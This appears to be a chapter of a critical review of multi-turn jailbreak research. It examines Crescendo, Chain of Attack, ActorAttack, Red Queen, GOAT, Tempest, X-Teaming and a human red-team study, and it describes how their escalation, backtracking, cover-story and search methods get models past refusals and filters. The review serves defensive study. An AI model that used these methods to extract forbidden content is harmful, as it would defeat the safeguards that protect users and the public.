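*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, described a similar attack called Crescendo. It opens with a general question about a subject and then builds on the target's replies, so the user rarely has to state the forbidden goal. In one example, the user ends by telling the chatbot to make its own text angrier, and can repeat this as often as necessary. One of the hobbyists had used the same trick on a forum post.

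The researchers first carried out the attack by hand, on ten tasks and seven chat systems, with at most four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, although a filter on Google's service caught the finished reply in two of these. The tasks ranged from dangerous instructions to a profanity-filled rant about inflation, so some successes are more serious than others.

They then automated the process with a tool called Crescendomation, which uses GPT-4 as the attacker. The tool gives GPT-4 a description of the method, some examples of successful conversations and the task. GPT-4 writes an opening question, and the tool sends it to the target. A judge checks whether the target refused or a filter was triggered. If either happened, the tool deletes the question from the target's conversation and GPT-4 writes another. Otherwise the reply stays in the conversation, and a second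 check scores from 0 to 100 how much of the task the target has completed. GPT-4 then receives the score, the latest reply and summaries of the earlier ones, and writes the next question.

In the notation used earlier, backtracking means that the history only grows when the target cooperates:

H_t = H_{t-1} if the target refuses

H_t = H_{t-1} followed by (q_t, r_t) if it does not

The attacker model keeps a separate record that includes the refused questions, so it can learn from every refusal. The target's own history contains no refusals. If the tool asked the detective-novel chatbot who forged the will and the chatbot refused to reveal the ending, the tool would remove that question from the chatbot's history and perhaps ask which of the motives the chatbot had listed matters most in the last chapter.

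This also gives each step of the conversation several chances to succeed. If each new wording works at a given step 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of four wordings works about 76% of the time.

By default, the tool ran ten separate conversations for each task, each with up to ten rounds and ten rephrased questions. In the published pseudocode, a refused question uses up a round, which would limit the tool to 100 messages per task. But the researchers also ran a test with ten rounds and twenty rephrasings, which only makes sense if refused questions don't use up rounds. In that case, the default limit would be 200 messages. The Contextual Interaction Attack in its standard form would send 30 messages in ten conversations.

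Backtracking helped on the harder tasks. When Russinovich and colleagues varied the number of rephrasings against GPT-4, one task still succeeded every time without any, while another became difficult. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 partly made up for this.

GPT-4 also served as the judge. Its output sometimes stated that the target had completed the task but did not label the attempt a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate its safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to review the first one's reasoning, and they read the highest-scoring replies themselves. They still found errors, including one task on Claude 3 where human review found at least three more successes than the judge had.

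### Leaving out a turn

The most informative experiment in the Crescendo paper used a short conversation only to get LLaMA-2 70b, Meta's largest open model at the time, to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a short history of the word, and the third for a paragraph using the word, which the message called "it".

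Because LLaMA-2 is an open model, the researchers could read the probability of each possible next word directly instead of sampling many replies. They treated the probability that the reply began with "Sure" as the chance of compliance, and the probability that it began with "I", as in "I cannot", as the chance of refusal.

The model complied with the second message 99.99% of the time when it followed the first, compared with 36.2% when it opened the conversation. After both earlier messages, the model complied with the third 99.9% of the time. When the researchers left out the first message but kept a successful answer to the second, compliance with the third fell to 17.3%. When they restored the full sequence but changed the third message to name the swear word instead of saying "it", compliance dropped below 1%.

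The first comparison shows that an early turn can matter even when a later turn seems to cover its subject. A history of one swear word already introduces the word and an academic tone, but the model usually refused when the broader history didn't come first.

The result for the last message is harder to interpret, because Russinovich and colleagues both removed the reference to the earlier replies and put a swear word into the user's message. They took the result as evidence for the advantage of using the model's own text, but LLaMA-2 may have refused because of the swear word. A message that referred to the model's text and also contained a different swear word would have helped separate the two explanations. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, borrowed answers worked as well as the target's own, which suggests that keeping the forbidden content out of the user's request may matter more than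 who wrote it.

The same result is a problem for the foot-in-the-door explanation. In *Crescendo*, a 2025 article for the computing association USENIX, two of the researchers, Russinovich and Salem, used that effect to explain why the attack works and wrote that the conversation had "conditioned" the model. In both versions of the experiment, LLaMA-2 had agreed to the same two small requests and then received a third request for essentially the same paragraph. If earlier agreement were the main cause, naming the word should not have reduced compliance from almost certain to almost impossible.

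The researchers also examined the reply just before the final request by adding it to the history one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each sentence, but dipped when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. The probability still reached 100% without the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible. The dip suggests that a model may be more likely to refuse later if it mentions the sensitive side of a subject as it goes along, which could serve as a defence.

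These results come from one mild task on one model, and a reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal or a useless answer. But the experiment held most of the conversation fixed and changed one part at a time, which studies of hostile conversations before 2024 had not done.

### Averages and successes in ten runs

In a later version of the paper, Russinovich and Salem compared Crescendo with four other attacks on the same 50 AdvBench requests that Cheng and colleagues had used. Two work within a single message. PAIR uses an attacker model to repeatedly improve the message, and many-shot jailbreaking puts more than a hundred examples of a chatbot complying in front of the request. The others were the Contextual Interaction Attack and Chain of Attack, a multi-turn method that appeared after Crescendo's first version.

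| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, any success | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |

The average is the share of all runs that succeeded. Ten runs on each of the 50 requests made 500 runs, and the Contextual Interaction Attack succeeded in 178 of them on GPT-4 and Crescendo in 281. The second measure is the ASR as defined earlier, applied to the same ten runs per request. By this measure, the Contextual Interaction Attack succeeded on 41 requests and Crescendo on 49.

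The second measure is higher because each request was run ten times. If every run of the Contextual Interaction Attack had the same 35.6% chance of success, about 98.8% of requests would have had at least one success. The actual figure was 82%, so the chances must have varied between requests. The attack failed every time on nine requests and averaged 4.3 successes in ten runs on the rest. Crescendo failed every time on only one request and averaged 5.7 successes on the others, so it was more reliable and also worked on requests where the older attack never did.

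The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. On GPT-4, PAIR had a higher average success rate than many-shot jailbreaking but a lower rate when one success in any attempt was enough. The second measure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely. The average better reflects what a single conversation is likely to produce, and it is less sensitive to a judge that occasionally passes a failed reply. Chain of Attack has identical figures on both measures, which would happen if the researchers ran it only once per request or if its result never varied.

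On GPT-4, Crescendo's average score was 16.2 percentage points higher than the next best attack's. The abstract gives its advantage as "29-61%", calculated by dividing each gap by Crescendo's own score. Dividing by the other attack's score, as is usual, would give about 41% to 155%. The paper's method makes the advantage look smaller, but readers could easily mistake the range for percentage points.

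A bigger concern is that the older attack did much worse than in its original tests. Cheng and colleagues reported an 86% success rate on GPT-4 from a single pass over the requests, whereas Russinovich and colleagues got an average of 35.6% from what was nominally the same attack. The first group used human judges and the second used GPT-4. They also used different settings for the randomness of replies and may have attacked different versions of GPT-4. Neither paper shows which difference was responsible. The gap between the two results for the older attack is larger than the gap between that attack and Crescendo.

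The researchers also tried asking directly ten times for each of their own 15 tasks, though the table omits this baseline. GPT-4 carried out some tasks without any jailbreak and refused others every time, while Crescendo succeeded on every task in at least two of ten runs. On 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, Crescendo's average success rate against GPT-4 was 63.2%, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. Counting a request as a success if any attempt worked, the rates were 91% and 70%.

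### Whether Crescendo was a new class of attack

Russinovich and colleagues called Crescendo "a new class of multi-turn jailbreaks", and Russinovich and Salem repeated in 2025 that it was a new class, not just a new jailbreak. The published paper acknowledges some predecessors. It describes the Contextual Interaction Attack as an alternative that writes all the turns at once, and it mentions an existing set of two-turn jailbreaks, even though its introduction says all current benchmarks are single-turn. It does not cite Zhou and colleagues, who had already reached the same diagnosis, or Wang and colleagues, who had used the foot-in-the-door comparison and a form of backtracking.

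According to its inventors, Crescendo differs from other jailbreaks in that the user's messages are harmless and the target's own output steers the conversation. Neither feature was entirely new. Cheng and colleagues had also required every preparatory question to be harmless, and their experiments had shown how much the answers contributed. The last question in their printed sample sequence uses a pronoun to refer to the earlier text, as Crescendo's final message does.

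The clearer difference from the Contextual Interaction Attack is that Crescendo adapts each question to the target's last reply. To see how much this helped, the researchers replayed questions that had worked on other models, unchanged, against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. On one task the old questions still succeeded at least 90% of the time, but on some others they almost never did, and conversations tailored to the target did better overall. Some of the replayed questions referred to things the new target had never said, a disadvantage shared by any list of questions written in advance.

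Adaptation makes Crescendo a better search procedure, but Crescendo has not been shown to exploit a new weakness under the test adopted earlier. None of these papers reports repairing a model against the February attacks and then trying Crescendo on it, or comparing how the attacks work inside a model. A monitor that followed the direction of a whole conversation could in principle catch both Crescendo and the Contextual Interaction Attack. Calling Crescendo a "new class" is reasonable if that only means it differs from single-turn jailbreaks, but earlier multi-turn attacks already belonged to that class.

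The papers may not have been published in the order the attacks were discovered. Russinovich and Salem wrote that they notified OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic three months before publication. If they meant publication of the April 2024 version, Microsoft's researchers had the attack by January, before any of the February papers came out. Crescendo would then be a fourth independent discovery, though still a year after the hobbyists described theirs.

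Crescendo became influential partly because the researchers released a tool for running it, Crescendomation, with the paper. The tool was part of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, so other people could run the attack without writing their own version. One of the companies the researchers had notified worked with them to improve its filters. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2025) published the peer-reviewed version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. By then, other researchers had begun using Crescendo as the standard baseline for their own multi-turn methods.

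## Chain of Attack, ActorAttack and human red teams, May to October 2024

Five papers on multi-turn attacks followed Crescendo between May and October 2024. Four proposed other ways of building the conversation, and the fifth replaced the attacker model with paid experts.

### Steering by similarity to the goal

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, started from 12 attack conversations that they had designed by hand. As these conversations approached their goals, the target's replies generally came closer in meaning to the forbidden request. The researchers measured this with SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If g is the goal, the score at turn t is

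S_t = sim(g, M(q_t | H_{t-1}))

Chain of Attack uses this score to steer. An attacker model first drafts a series of up to five questions. The program sends the next question to the target twice, once in the conversation and once with no history, and scores the second reply as well:

S'_t = sim(g, M(q_t))

It then follows three rules:

- If S_t is higher than both S_{t-1} and S'_t, the program keeps the question and moves on.
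- If S_t is lower than S_{t-1} but S'_t is higher, the history is getting in the way, so the program goes back a turn.
- In all other cases, the attacker model rewrites the question.

Suppose the chatbot has said that the detective novel is about betrayal inside a family. If its next reply is about the sister's debts, the program would keep the question because the reply is closer to the ending. It would rewrite the question or go back if the reply were about the author's childhood, which is further from the ending.

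GPT-3.5 separately judged whether each reply had met the goal, answering only yes or no. These answers are little help in the middle of a conversation, because they are all "no" until the last reply. The similarity score shows whether the replies are getting closer to the goal, as GPT-4's scores did in Crescendo. It takes less computation than a GPT-4 score and is always available, whereas GPT-4 can refuse to judge a reply. But it measures only how closely a reply's meaning matches the request, so a refusal can still score high. "I cannot reveal who forged the will" is close in meaning to a request to reveal who forged the will. Yang and colleagues noted that refusals may lower the score, but nothing in the measure guarantees it.

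The comparison with the history-free reply is the more original part. It tests at every turn whether the earlier conversation is helping the attack. Most multi-turn papers tested this only after the attack, if at all.

On 50 harmful requests to GPT-3.5, the questions drafted in advance succeeded 28% of the time. With steering and rewriting, the rate rose to 68%, compared with 60% for the single-turn attack PAIR. On Llama-2-7b, steering and rewriting raised the rate from 4% to 28%, compared with 10% for PAIR. The feedback clearly helped, but Yang and colleagues added the similarity rules and the rewriting together. They did not test a version that rewrote its questions using only the judge's verdicts, so it is unknown how much the similarity rules contributed.

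They also found that most successful attacks took about three turns, and that the method tended to become a single-turn jailbreak on the most blatant requests.

Other groups had much less success with Chain of Attack. It reached 22% on GPT-4 in Russinovich and Salem's comparison. The ActorAttack team measured between 8% and 25.5% on six models and found that the method's questions drifted away from the goal as the conversation went on, although it was designed to prevent this. Both groups were promoting rival attacks and used different requests and judges, but the Contextual Interaction Attack had also been much less successful when other people ran it.

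### Contexts prepared around a request

Sun, Zhang and colleagues proposed the Context Fusion Attack in *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* (August 2024). An attacker model picks out the key terms of a request and writes a few questions about them. It then rewords the request, replacing the most alarming terms with references to that discussion. A reader of the novel might ask about the family, the house and the will, and then ask what the sister had done to "the document".

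Sun and colleagues described refusal as a threshold. The target refuses when the apparent harm of a message, V, exceeds a limit τ. They made two assumptions about conversations:

τ (single message) < τ (conversation)

V (final message) < τ (conversation) < V (original request)

The first explanation is that a model is more lenient in a conversation because multi-turn safety data is scarce. The second is that the final message looks less harmful than the original request because the context carries part of the meaning. Either could be enough on its own. For example, if the original request scores 0.9 for harm, the limit is 0.5 and the reworded message scores 0.4, the attack works without any extra leniency. The experiments measured neither the score V nor the limit τ, so a high success rate does not favour one explanation over the other.

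The attack reached 21% on Llama 3, compared with 8% for the best of three rivals. On GPT-3.5 the ranking depended on the judge. Judges taken from earlier attack papers gave 78% to Chain of Utterances, a 2023 attack that presents the request as part of a dialogue, and 71% to the new attack. Two safety classifiers gave them 56% and 68%. On the GPT-4 website the new attack reached 90%, compared with 20% for Chain of Attack, but this result came from testing a subset of requests by hand, and Sun and colleagues did not report the subset's size.

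The closest earlier method is the Contextual Interaction Attack from February, which also used harmless questions prepared in advance. Sun and colleagues removed alarming words more systematically, but did not cite that paper or compare the two methods. On this evidence, their attack changes the search method and shows no sign of exploiting a new weakness.

*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) hid the purpose of the request behind a cover story. The user claims to be protecting others from someone who is planning harm, and asks what the plan might look like in order to recognise it. A reader of the novel could say that a friend plans to spoil the ending for a book club, and ask for an example of what the friend might say.

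The researchers wrote 40 such scenarios with the help of a language model and combined them with 1,400 harmful actions to make 56,000 test cases. They gave each target the complete scenario and judged its reply. Red Queen is therefore a prepared script, like the privacy attack by Li, Guo and colleagues. Unlike Crescendo, it does not adapt when the target resists.

As a control, they also put all the user's messages from a scenario into a single message. The multi-turn versions did better on average on eight of ten models. Using several turns raised the success rate from 20.4% to 68.3% on Llama 3 70B and from 64.7% to 82.1% on GPT-4o. The cover story therefore accounted for much of the attack's success on GPT-4o even in a single message. On the smaller Llama 3 8B, using several turns lowered the success rate from 36.8% to 19.8%, and on GPT-4o mini from 49.1% to 44.9%.

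Jiang and colleagues attributed the results to weak theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people know or intend. Earlier studies had found this weakness in language models, but Jiang and colleagues did not test for it in the models they attacked. Larger models were also more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family. Weak theory of mind can't easily explain this, unless larger models are better at following the story but not much better at recognizing the intent behind it.

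On 100 sample replies, four existing judges agreed poorly with human labels, and Llama Guard missed 75% of the harmful replies, partly because they contained warnings that they were fictional. The researchers wrote their own instructions for a judge, which agreed with people 96% of the time. This judge counted a reply as harmful if it offered a relevant plan that could help someone commit a crime, even if the plan was not detailed or accurate.

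### ActorAttack and its network

In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) designed ActorAttack to produce varied openings, because an attacker model that always opens the same way will tend to fail the same way. They drew the method from actor-network theory, a sociological approach associated with Bruno Latour. Latour studied how scientific facts and technologies come out of networks of relationships, and gave objects such as instruments and documents the same standing in those networks as people.

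The attack sorts the people and things connected with a harmful request into six types, according to whether they help create, carry out, distribute, receive, facilitate or regulate it. An attacker model then names specific examples of each type. For the forged will, it might list the sister, the solicitor who stored the document, the pen, a newspaper that reported the dispute and the detective. Each example, together with its connection to the request, is a possible starting point.

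From each starting point, the attacker model writes a plan of how the subject should move step by step towards the goal. It then writes the questions by playing both sides of the conversation, guessing what the target would reply:

q_i ~ p(q | g, c, z, q_1, r̂_1, ..., q_{i-1}, r̂_{i-1})

Here c is the starting point, z is the plan and the r̂'s are the guessed replies. The attacker has not yet sent anything to the real target. The method therefore falls between the fully prepared Contextual Interaction Attack and the adaptive Crescendo.

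An optional last stage adapts the attack to the real target's replies. If the target does not recognise the person or thing, the program abandons that route. If the target refuses, the program deletes the question and rewords it, up to a fixed number of times, which is backtracking again. Without this stage, the attack succeeded on 72.7% of requests on average across five models, so conversations rehearsed with GPT-4o worked quite well on other models. Adapting to the real target raised the average to 81.2%.

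By default, ActorAttack tried three starting points per request and sent up to five questions from each. Its success rate averaged 77.7% across six models, compared with 49.3% for Crescendo and 19.3% for Chain of Attack. On o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it succeeded 60% of the time, and no other attack exceeded 14%. GPT-4o scored the responses on a five-point scale, and only the highest score counted as a success. On each of three target models, the success rate based on GPT-4o's scores was within six percentage points of the rate based on the majority view of ten people.

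### Whether the theory does any work

Ren and colleagues tested whether all six types were useful. Each type succeeded on its own between 32% and 72% of the time, depending on the model. Adding types one at a time raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 44% with one to 80% with all six. They concluded that different types expose different weaknesses and that the categories were necessary.

But each new type also added three starting points, so with six types the attacker had 18 tries at each request instead of three. If the types succeeded independently of each other, their separate rates on GPT-4o imply that at least one would have worked on about 97% of requests. The actual figure was 80%, which shows that several types failed on many of the same requests, and that the types overlap more than the conclusion suggests.

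A fairer test would compare the six types with 18 starting points of a single type. An even better one would also include a model told only to list varied people and things connected with the request. Ren and colleagues reported neither comparison. They showed that their questions varied more between runs than Crescendo's or Chain of Attack's, but asking for variety could have produced that result without Latour's theory.

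The attack also uses very little of the theory. Actor-network theory is mainly about how actors affect one another, but Ren and colleagues' network is a two-layer tree in which every person or thing connects only to the harmful request. The attack keeps only a checklist that prompts the attacker model to consider objects and institutions as well as people. This may well lead the model to openings that a plain instruction would miss, but nobody has shown that it does.

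For their 2026 review, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested ActorAttack's starting points separately from the steps that follow them. They ran the attack on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, varying the number of routes and, in a separate test, removing the step-by-step reasoning that leads from each starting point to the goal. More routes helped on every model, with diminishing gains. Removing the reasoning made the attack much less successful on all three, and they concluded that the reasoning was the main source of its success.

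The comparison is imperfect because removing a component completely is a harsher test than reducing it. The shrinking gains are also consistent with extra routes mostly acting as extra tries. Still, the result fits Ren and colleagues' findings on conversation length. Allowing five questions instead of two raised the success rate from 51% to 84.5% on GPT-4o and from 41.5% to 78.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although longer conversations also gave the attack more chances.

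If the review is right, the part of ActorAttack that came from sociology contributed less than its gradual escalation, which Crescendo and the February attacks already had. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) used ActorAttack as a baseline but ran it with a single starting point, which keeps the gradual escalation and removes the variety of starting points.

### One attack under three names

Ren and colleagues first called their paper "Derail Yourself" and their method ActorAttack. The current version is titled "LLMs Know Their Vulnerabilities" and calls the method ActorBreaker, though the code's web address still contains the old name. *GRAF* (2025), a paper on a rival attack, calls the method "Derail", while *TROJail* (2025) and the 2026 review call it ActorAttack.

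The method seems to have stayed much the same, since the summary in *GRAF* mentions the actor network, the varied paths and the rewriting of refused questions, all of which are in the current version. Some results have probably changed, because the current text gives averages of 45.0% for Crescendo and 18.3% for Chain of Attack, while the table beside it gives 49.3% and 19.3%. Short summaries by other researchers are not enough to show how much the experiments were revised.

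The new title emphasizes a larger claim. Ren and colleagues now say they have identified a new way for models to fail, which they call natural distribution shift. They say most jailbreaks distort a harmful request into something unusual, such as a cipher or a role play, while theirs uses ordinary questions about related subjects, which are common in a model's general training but rare in its safety training.

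This is a special case of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. ActorAttack also differs little from earlier multi-turn attacks. Ren and colleagues distinguish it from Crescendo because Crescendo relies on fixed instructions and handwritten examples, but those are given to the attacker model. In both attacks, the target sees only a series of ordinary questions. As evidence of a difference, they found that Llama Guard 2 rated ActorAttack's questions as less harmful than Crescendo's, but this suggests that the questions are better disguised, not that they exploit a different weakness.

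They also trained models on conversations from their own attack, but reported results only against that attack. Testing those models against Crescendo could have shown whether the two attacks exploit separate weaknesses.

Two of the other papers have also changed titles. The subtitle of *Red Queen* once referred to safeguarding models against "concealed multi-turn jailbreaking" and is now "Exposing Latent Multi-Turn Risks in Large Language Models". *Chain of Attack* seems to have gained the subtitle "Hide your intention through multi-turn interrogation", which appears in the reference list of *MJ* (2026). Anyone counting attacks by name could easily count some twice.

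### What the human red teams showed

The strongest evidence from these months came from human red teamers, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Li and Han's team worked at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, and suspected that researchers were overrating new defences by testing them only with automated single-turn attacks.

The researchers tested four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model. RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity when harmful content appears, LAT trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. The red teamers used an ordinary chat window and attempted 240 harmful requests from HarmBench against each defence. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including PAIR, and counted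 the requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Defence | Human red teamers | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers took the automated results for CYGNET from its developers' paper, which covered only some of these attacks and may have used different instructions for the model. In their abstract, the researchers report human success rates above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates. That is accurate for LAT and CYGNET, but the red teamers did not reach 70% against RR, and automated attacks already succeeded often against DERTA in the researchers' own tests.

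Lenient judging does not explain the gap, because a human success counted only if the red teamer, a second person and GPT-4o all accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the conversations that the people had approved.

The researchers published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 user messages, an average of 5.4 per conversation, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone. The dataset is smaller because the researchers removed sensitive material, including many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security. They also removed all the models' replies, so readers can't see what the red teamers were responding to.

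### Skill, time or turns

More than 91% of the successful HarmBench conversations had more than one turn. This does not show that the red teamers needed the extra turns, because someone with half an hour to attack a model will rarely stop after one message. Li, Han and colleagues did not ask anyone to attack in a single message, though they suggested it for future work.

Time and retries must explain some of the gap. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, with no limit on messages, and could switch between three settings for the randomness of replies. If the first person succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. In their comments, the red teamers also described backtracking by hand, by restarting conversations and returning to earlier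 points in them.

In a separate test, the red teamers tried to recover technical biology knowledge that researchers had trained a model to forget. They struggled to do this in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the limit and ended the test after a total of 240 hours of work. The red teamers then beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points. They had unlimited turns both with and without the time limit, so their better results here came from the extra time.

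Experience also helped the red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. They also learned how each defence tended to respond. One described a style of input that worked so well on CYGNET that it had become a "go-to", and another called a favourite trick the "workhorse" for DERTA. A person can reuse such a trick on the next request, whereas PAIR starts afresh each time. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had suspected that crowdworkers were learning in the same way.

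Many of the conversations did not use escalation either. The researchers sorted the red teamers' methods into seven tactics, only one of which depends entirely on having several turns. That tactic, which they compared to Crescendo, uses a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request. It worked against all four defences, as did disguising the harmful content and simply asking for it.

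Extra turns could even hinder an attack. Several red teamers reported that once RR had produced gibberish or LAT had refused, they could rarely recover the conversation. Crescendo avoids this problem by backtracking.

An automated attack with several turns would have helped to separate the causes. The researchers wrote that they left Crescendo out because no code for it was available when they ran their tests. ActorAttack later provided a rough substitute. It succeeded on 28% of HarmBench requests to a Llama-3-8B model protected by circuit breakers, the same kind of defence as RR. That falls between the 8.3% for the six single-turn attacks combined and the 51.7% for people. The judges and budgets differed, so these figures cannot show exactly how much each cause contributed to the gap. They do suggest that a program can close part of it by using several turns, and that human skill and persistence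 account for much of the rest.

Li, Han and colleagues warned against treating their results as a direct comparison of human and automated attackers. The study does make a convincing case that a low success rate for automated single-turn attacks is poor evidence that a defence will withstand a determined person.

### Who cited whom

The table lists the earlier multi-turn work each paper discussed and the attacks it used for comparison. CoSafe is a 2024 set of test conversations in which the last question refers back to earlier turns.

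| Paper | Earlier multi-turn work discussed | Attacks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, May | Li, Guo and colleagues; Chain of Utterances | PAIR |
| Li, Han and colleagues, August | Crescendo; Context Fusion Attack | Six automated single-turn attacks |
| Sun and colleagues, August | Li, Guo and colleagues; Chain of Utterances; Zhou and colleagues; Crescendo; Chain of Attack | PAIR; Chain of Utterances; Chain of Attack |
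| Jiang and colleagues, September | Chain of Utterances; CoSafe | Chain of Utterances; CoSafe; three attacks that disguise the request or set it in fiction |
| Ren and colleagues, October | Zhou and colleagues; Crescendo; Chain of Attack; CoSafe; Context Fusion Attack; Red Queen; the human red-team study | Crescendo; Chain of Attack; eight single-turn attacks |

Only Ren and colleagues compared their attack with Crescendo in tests. Yang and colleagues did not mention Crescendo, which had come out a month before their paper, but they probably had little chance to. Their reference list contains nothing from 2024, and they consulted one of the web pages it cites on 5 December 2023. Most of their work may therefore predate the February papers, which would make Chain of Attack another independent discovery.

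That excuse does not apply to the later papers. None of them discussed the Contextual Interaction Attack, which is the method most similar to Sun and colleagues', or the February paper on the foot-in-the-door effect, which had already described backtracking. Li, Han and colleagues did cite the interviews in which hobbyists had described escalation.

Jiang and colleagues called Red Queen the first attack to combine several turns with hidden intent, but Zhou and colleagues had split harmful questions into innocent-looking ones seven months earlier. Crescendo had also kept its goal out of the user's messages. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, still repeats the claim that Red Queen was the first jailbreak to hide malicious intent in a conversation of several rounds.

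## Automated attackers, October 2024 to late 2026

Crescendo already used a program to write its questions, but its researchers chose the structure of the conversation in advance. From October 2024, researchers let the program decide more of that structure, and their papers are mostly about how it searches for a conversation that jailbreaks the model.

### Choosing among known tactics

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes an attacker model meant to imitate people who pick up jailbreaks online and try one after another on a chatbot. The model works from short descriptions of seven tactics that people had already discovered. Some tell the target how to begin its reply, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023 with an agreeable opening. Others hide the harmful request among harmless ones or set it in fiction.

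Before each message, the attacker model writes notes on the target's last reply, its own progress towards the goal and the tactic to try next. If the detective-novel chatbot refused to say who forged the will, the attacker might note the refusal and ask for a scene in which the detective explains the case to a friend.

GOAT can escalate gradually, but it doesn't have to. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, it usually opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a more even mix of tactics by the last turn. With ten conversations of up to five turns for each request, it drew at least one unsafe reply on 97% of 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 88% of those to GPT-4 Turbo.

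Pavlova and colleagues credited Crescendo and the human red-team study with finding the multi-turn weakness. They presented GOAT as a search procedure and did not believe it introduced new risks beyond those of existing attacks. They wanted a program to cover the known risks so that human testers could spend their time looking for new ones.

### Several conversations at once

GOAT follows one conversation to the end and starts again if it fails. Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, kept several conversations going together. At each turn, the attacker model writes a few possible next messages for every conversation still in play, and the target answers all of them. A judge scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for a fully harmful answer, and the program adds up the scores within each conversation:

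Γ = γ(r_1) + γ(r_2) + ... + γ(r_t)

Here γ(r_t) is the score of the reply at turn t. The program continues the conversations with the highest totals and drops the others. It also shares useful details and tactics among the conversations after every reply.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an attack from 2023, had already used tree search to improve a single message. Tempest applied it to whole conversations. Tempest's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five.

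Extra tries could account for much of that rise. Five independent tries with a 41% chance each would succeed at least once with probability

1 - 0.59^5 ≈ 93%

The true figure for five separate conversations would probably be lower, because some requests are harder than others. In the same paper, GOAT succeeded on 46.6% of requests to GPT-4 with one conversation and 87.9% with ten. If each conversation had an independent 46.6% chance of success on every request, ten would have succeeded on more than 99%. Sharing information between branches therefore probably helped, but it isn't clear how much, because Zhou and Arel did not test five branches that shared nothing.

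They also describe Tempest's results as coming from a single attempt, but one Tempest attempt on GPT-4 took about 48 messages, compared with six for one GOAT conversation. When GOAT was given ten conversations, or 60 messages, Tempest led by nine percentage points on GPT-4 and one point on Llama 3.1 70B.

According to the paper's acknowledgements, an AI system called Zochi came up with the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while people checked the results and made the final edits. If AI systems can produce new attack papers, the number of named attacks becomes an even less reliable measure of the number of weaknesses.

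### A team of models

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divided the attacker's work into four jobs. A planner drafts many different plans, each with a character for the user to play, a setting and a route from a harmless subject to the goal. An attacker carries out a plan, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score falls, an optimizer rewrites the last message. The planner can also extend a plan that ends before reaching the goal.

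X-Teaming's researchers wanted more varied attack plans than ActorAttack produced. On a scale of how much plans differ in meaning, X-Teaming averaged 0.70 and ActorAttack 0.28. X-Teaming also had a higher success rate on GPT-4o, at 94.3% compared with 84.5%.

X-Teaming could also send many more messages than ActorAttack. Its ten plans of up to seven turns allow 70 messages per request before any rewriting, while ActorAttack's default allows 15. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Rahman and colleagues raised the limits to 50 plans of ten turns, but X-Teaming beat ActorAttack by only 67.9% to 66.5%. When they varied the number of plans against a specially trained Llama model, success rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40. They took this as evidence that variety helps, but each new plan was also another attempt, the same problem as with ActorAttack's six types of starting point.

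GPT-4o was both the verifier during the attack and the main judge afterwards. An attack that rewrites messages until the verifier's score goes up may exploit the verifier's mistakes as well as the target's. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of HarmBench's own classifier 84.5% of the time and those of Llama Guard 3 69.1% of the time.

That specially trained Llama model provides some of the best evidence on whether these attacks share a weakness. It was Llama-3-8B with further training on conversations from ActorAttack. Ren and colleagues had tested such training only against their own attack, but Rahman and colleagues give success rates for three:

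| Attack | Llama-3-8B | After training on ActorAttack's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

Training models against ActorAttack appears to have stopped most Crescendo attacks too, which suggests that the two exploit much the same weakness. The figures may come from experiments with different settings, but the drop in Crescendo's success rate is large.

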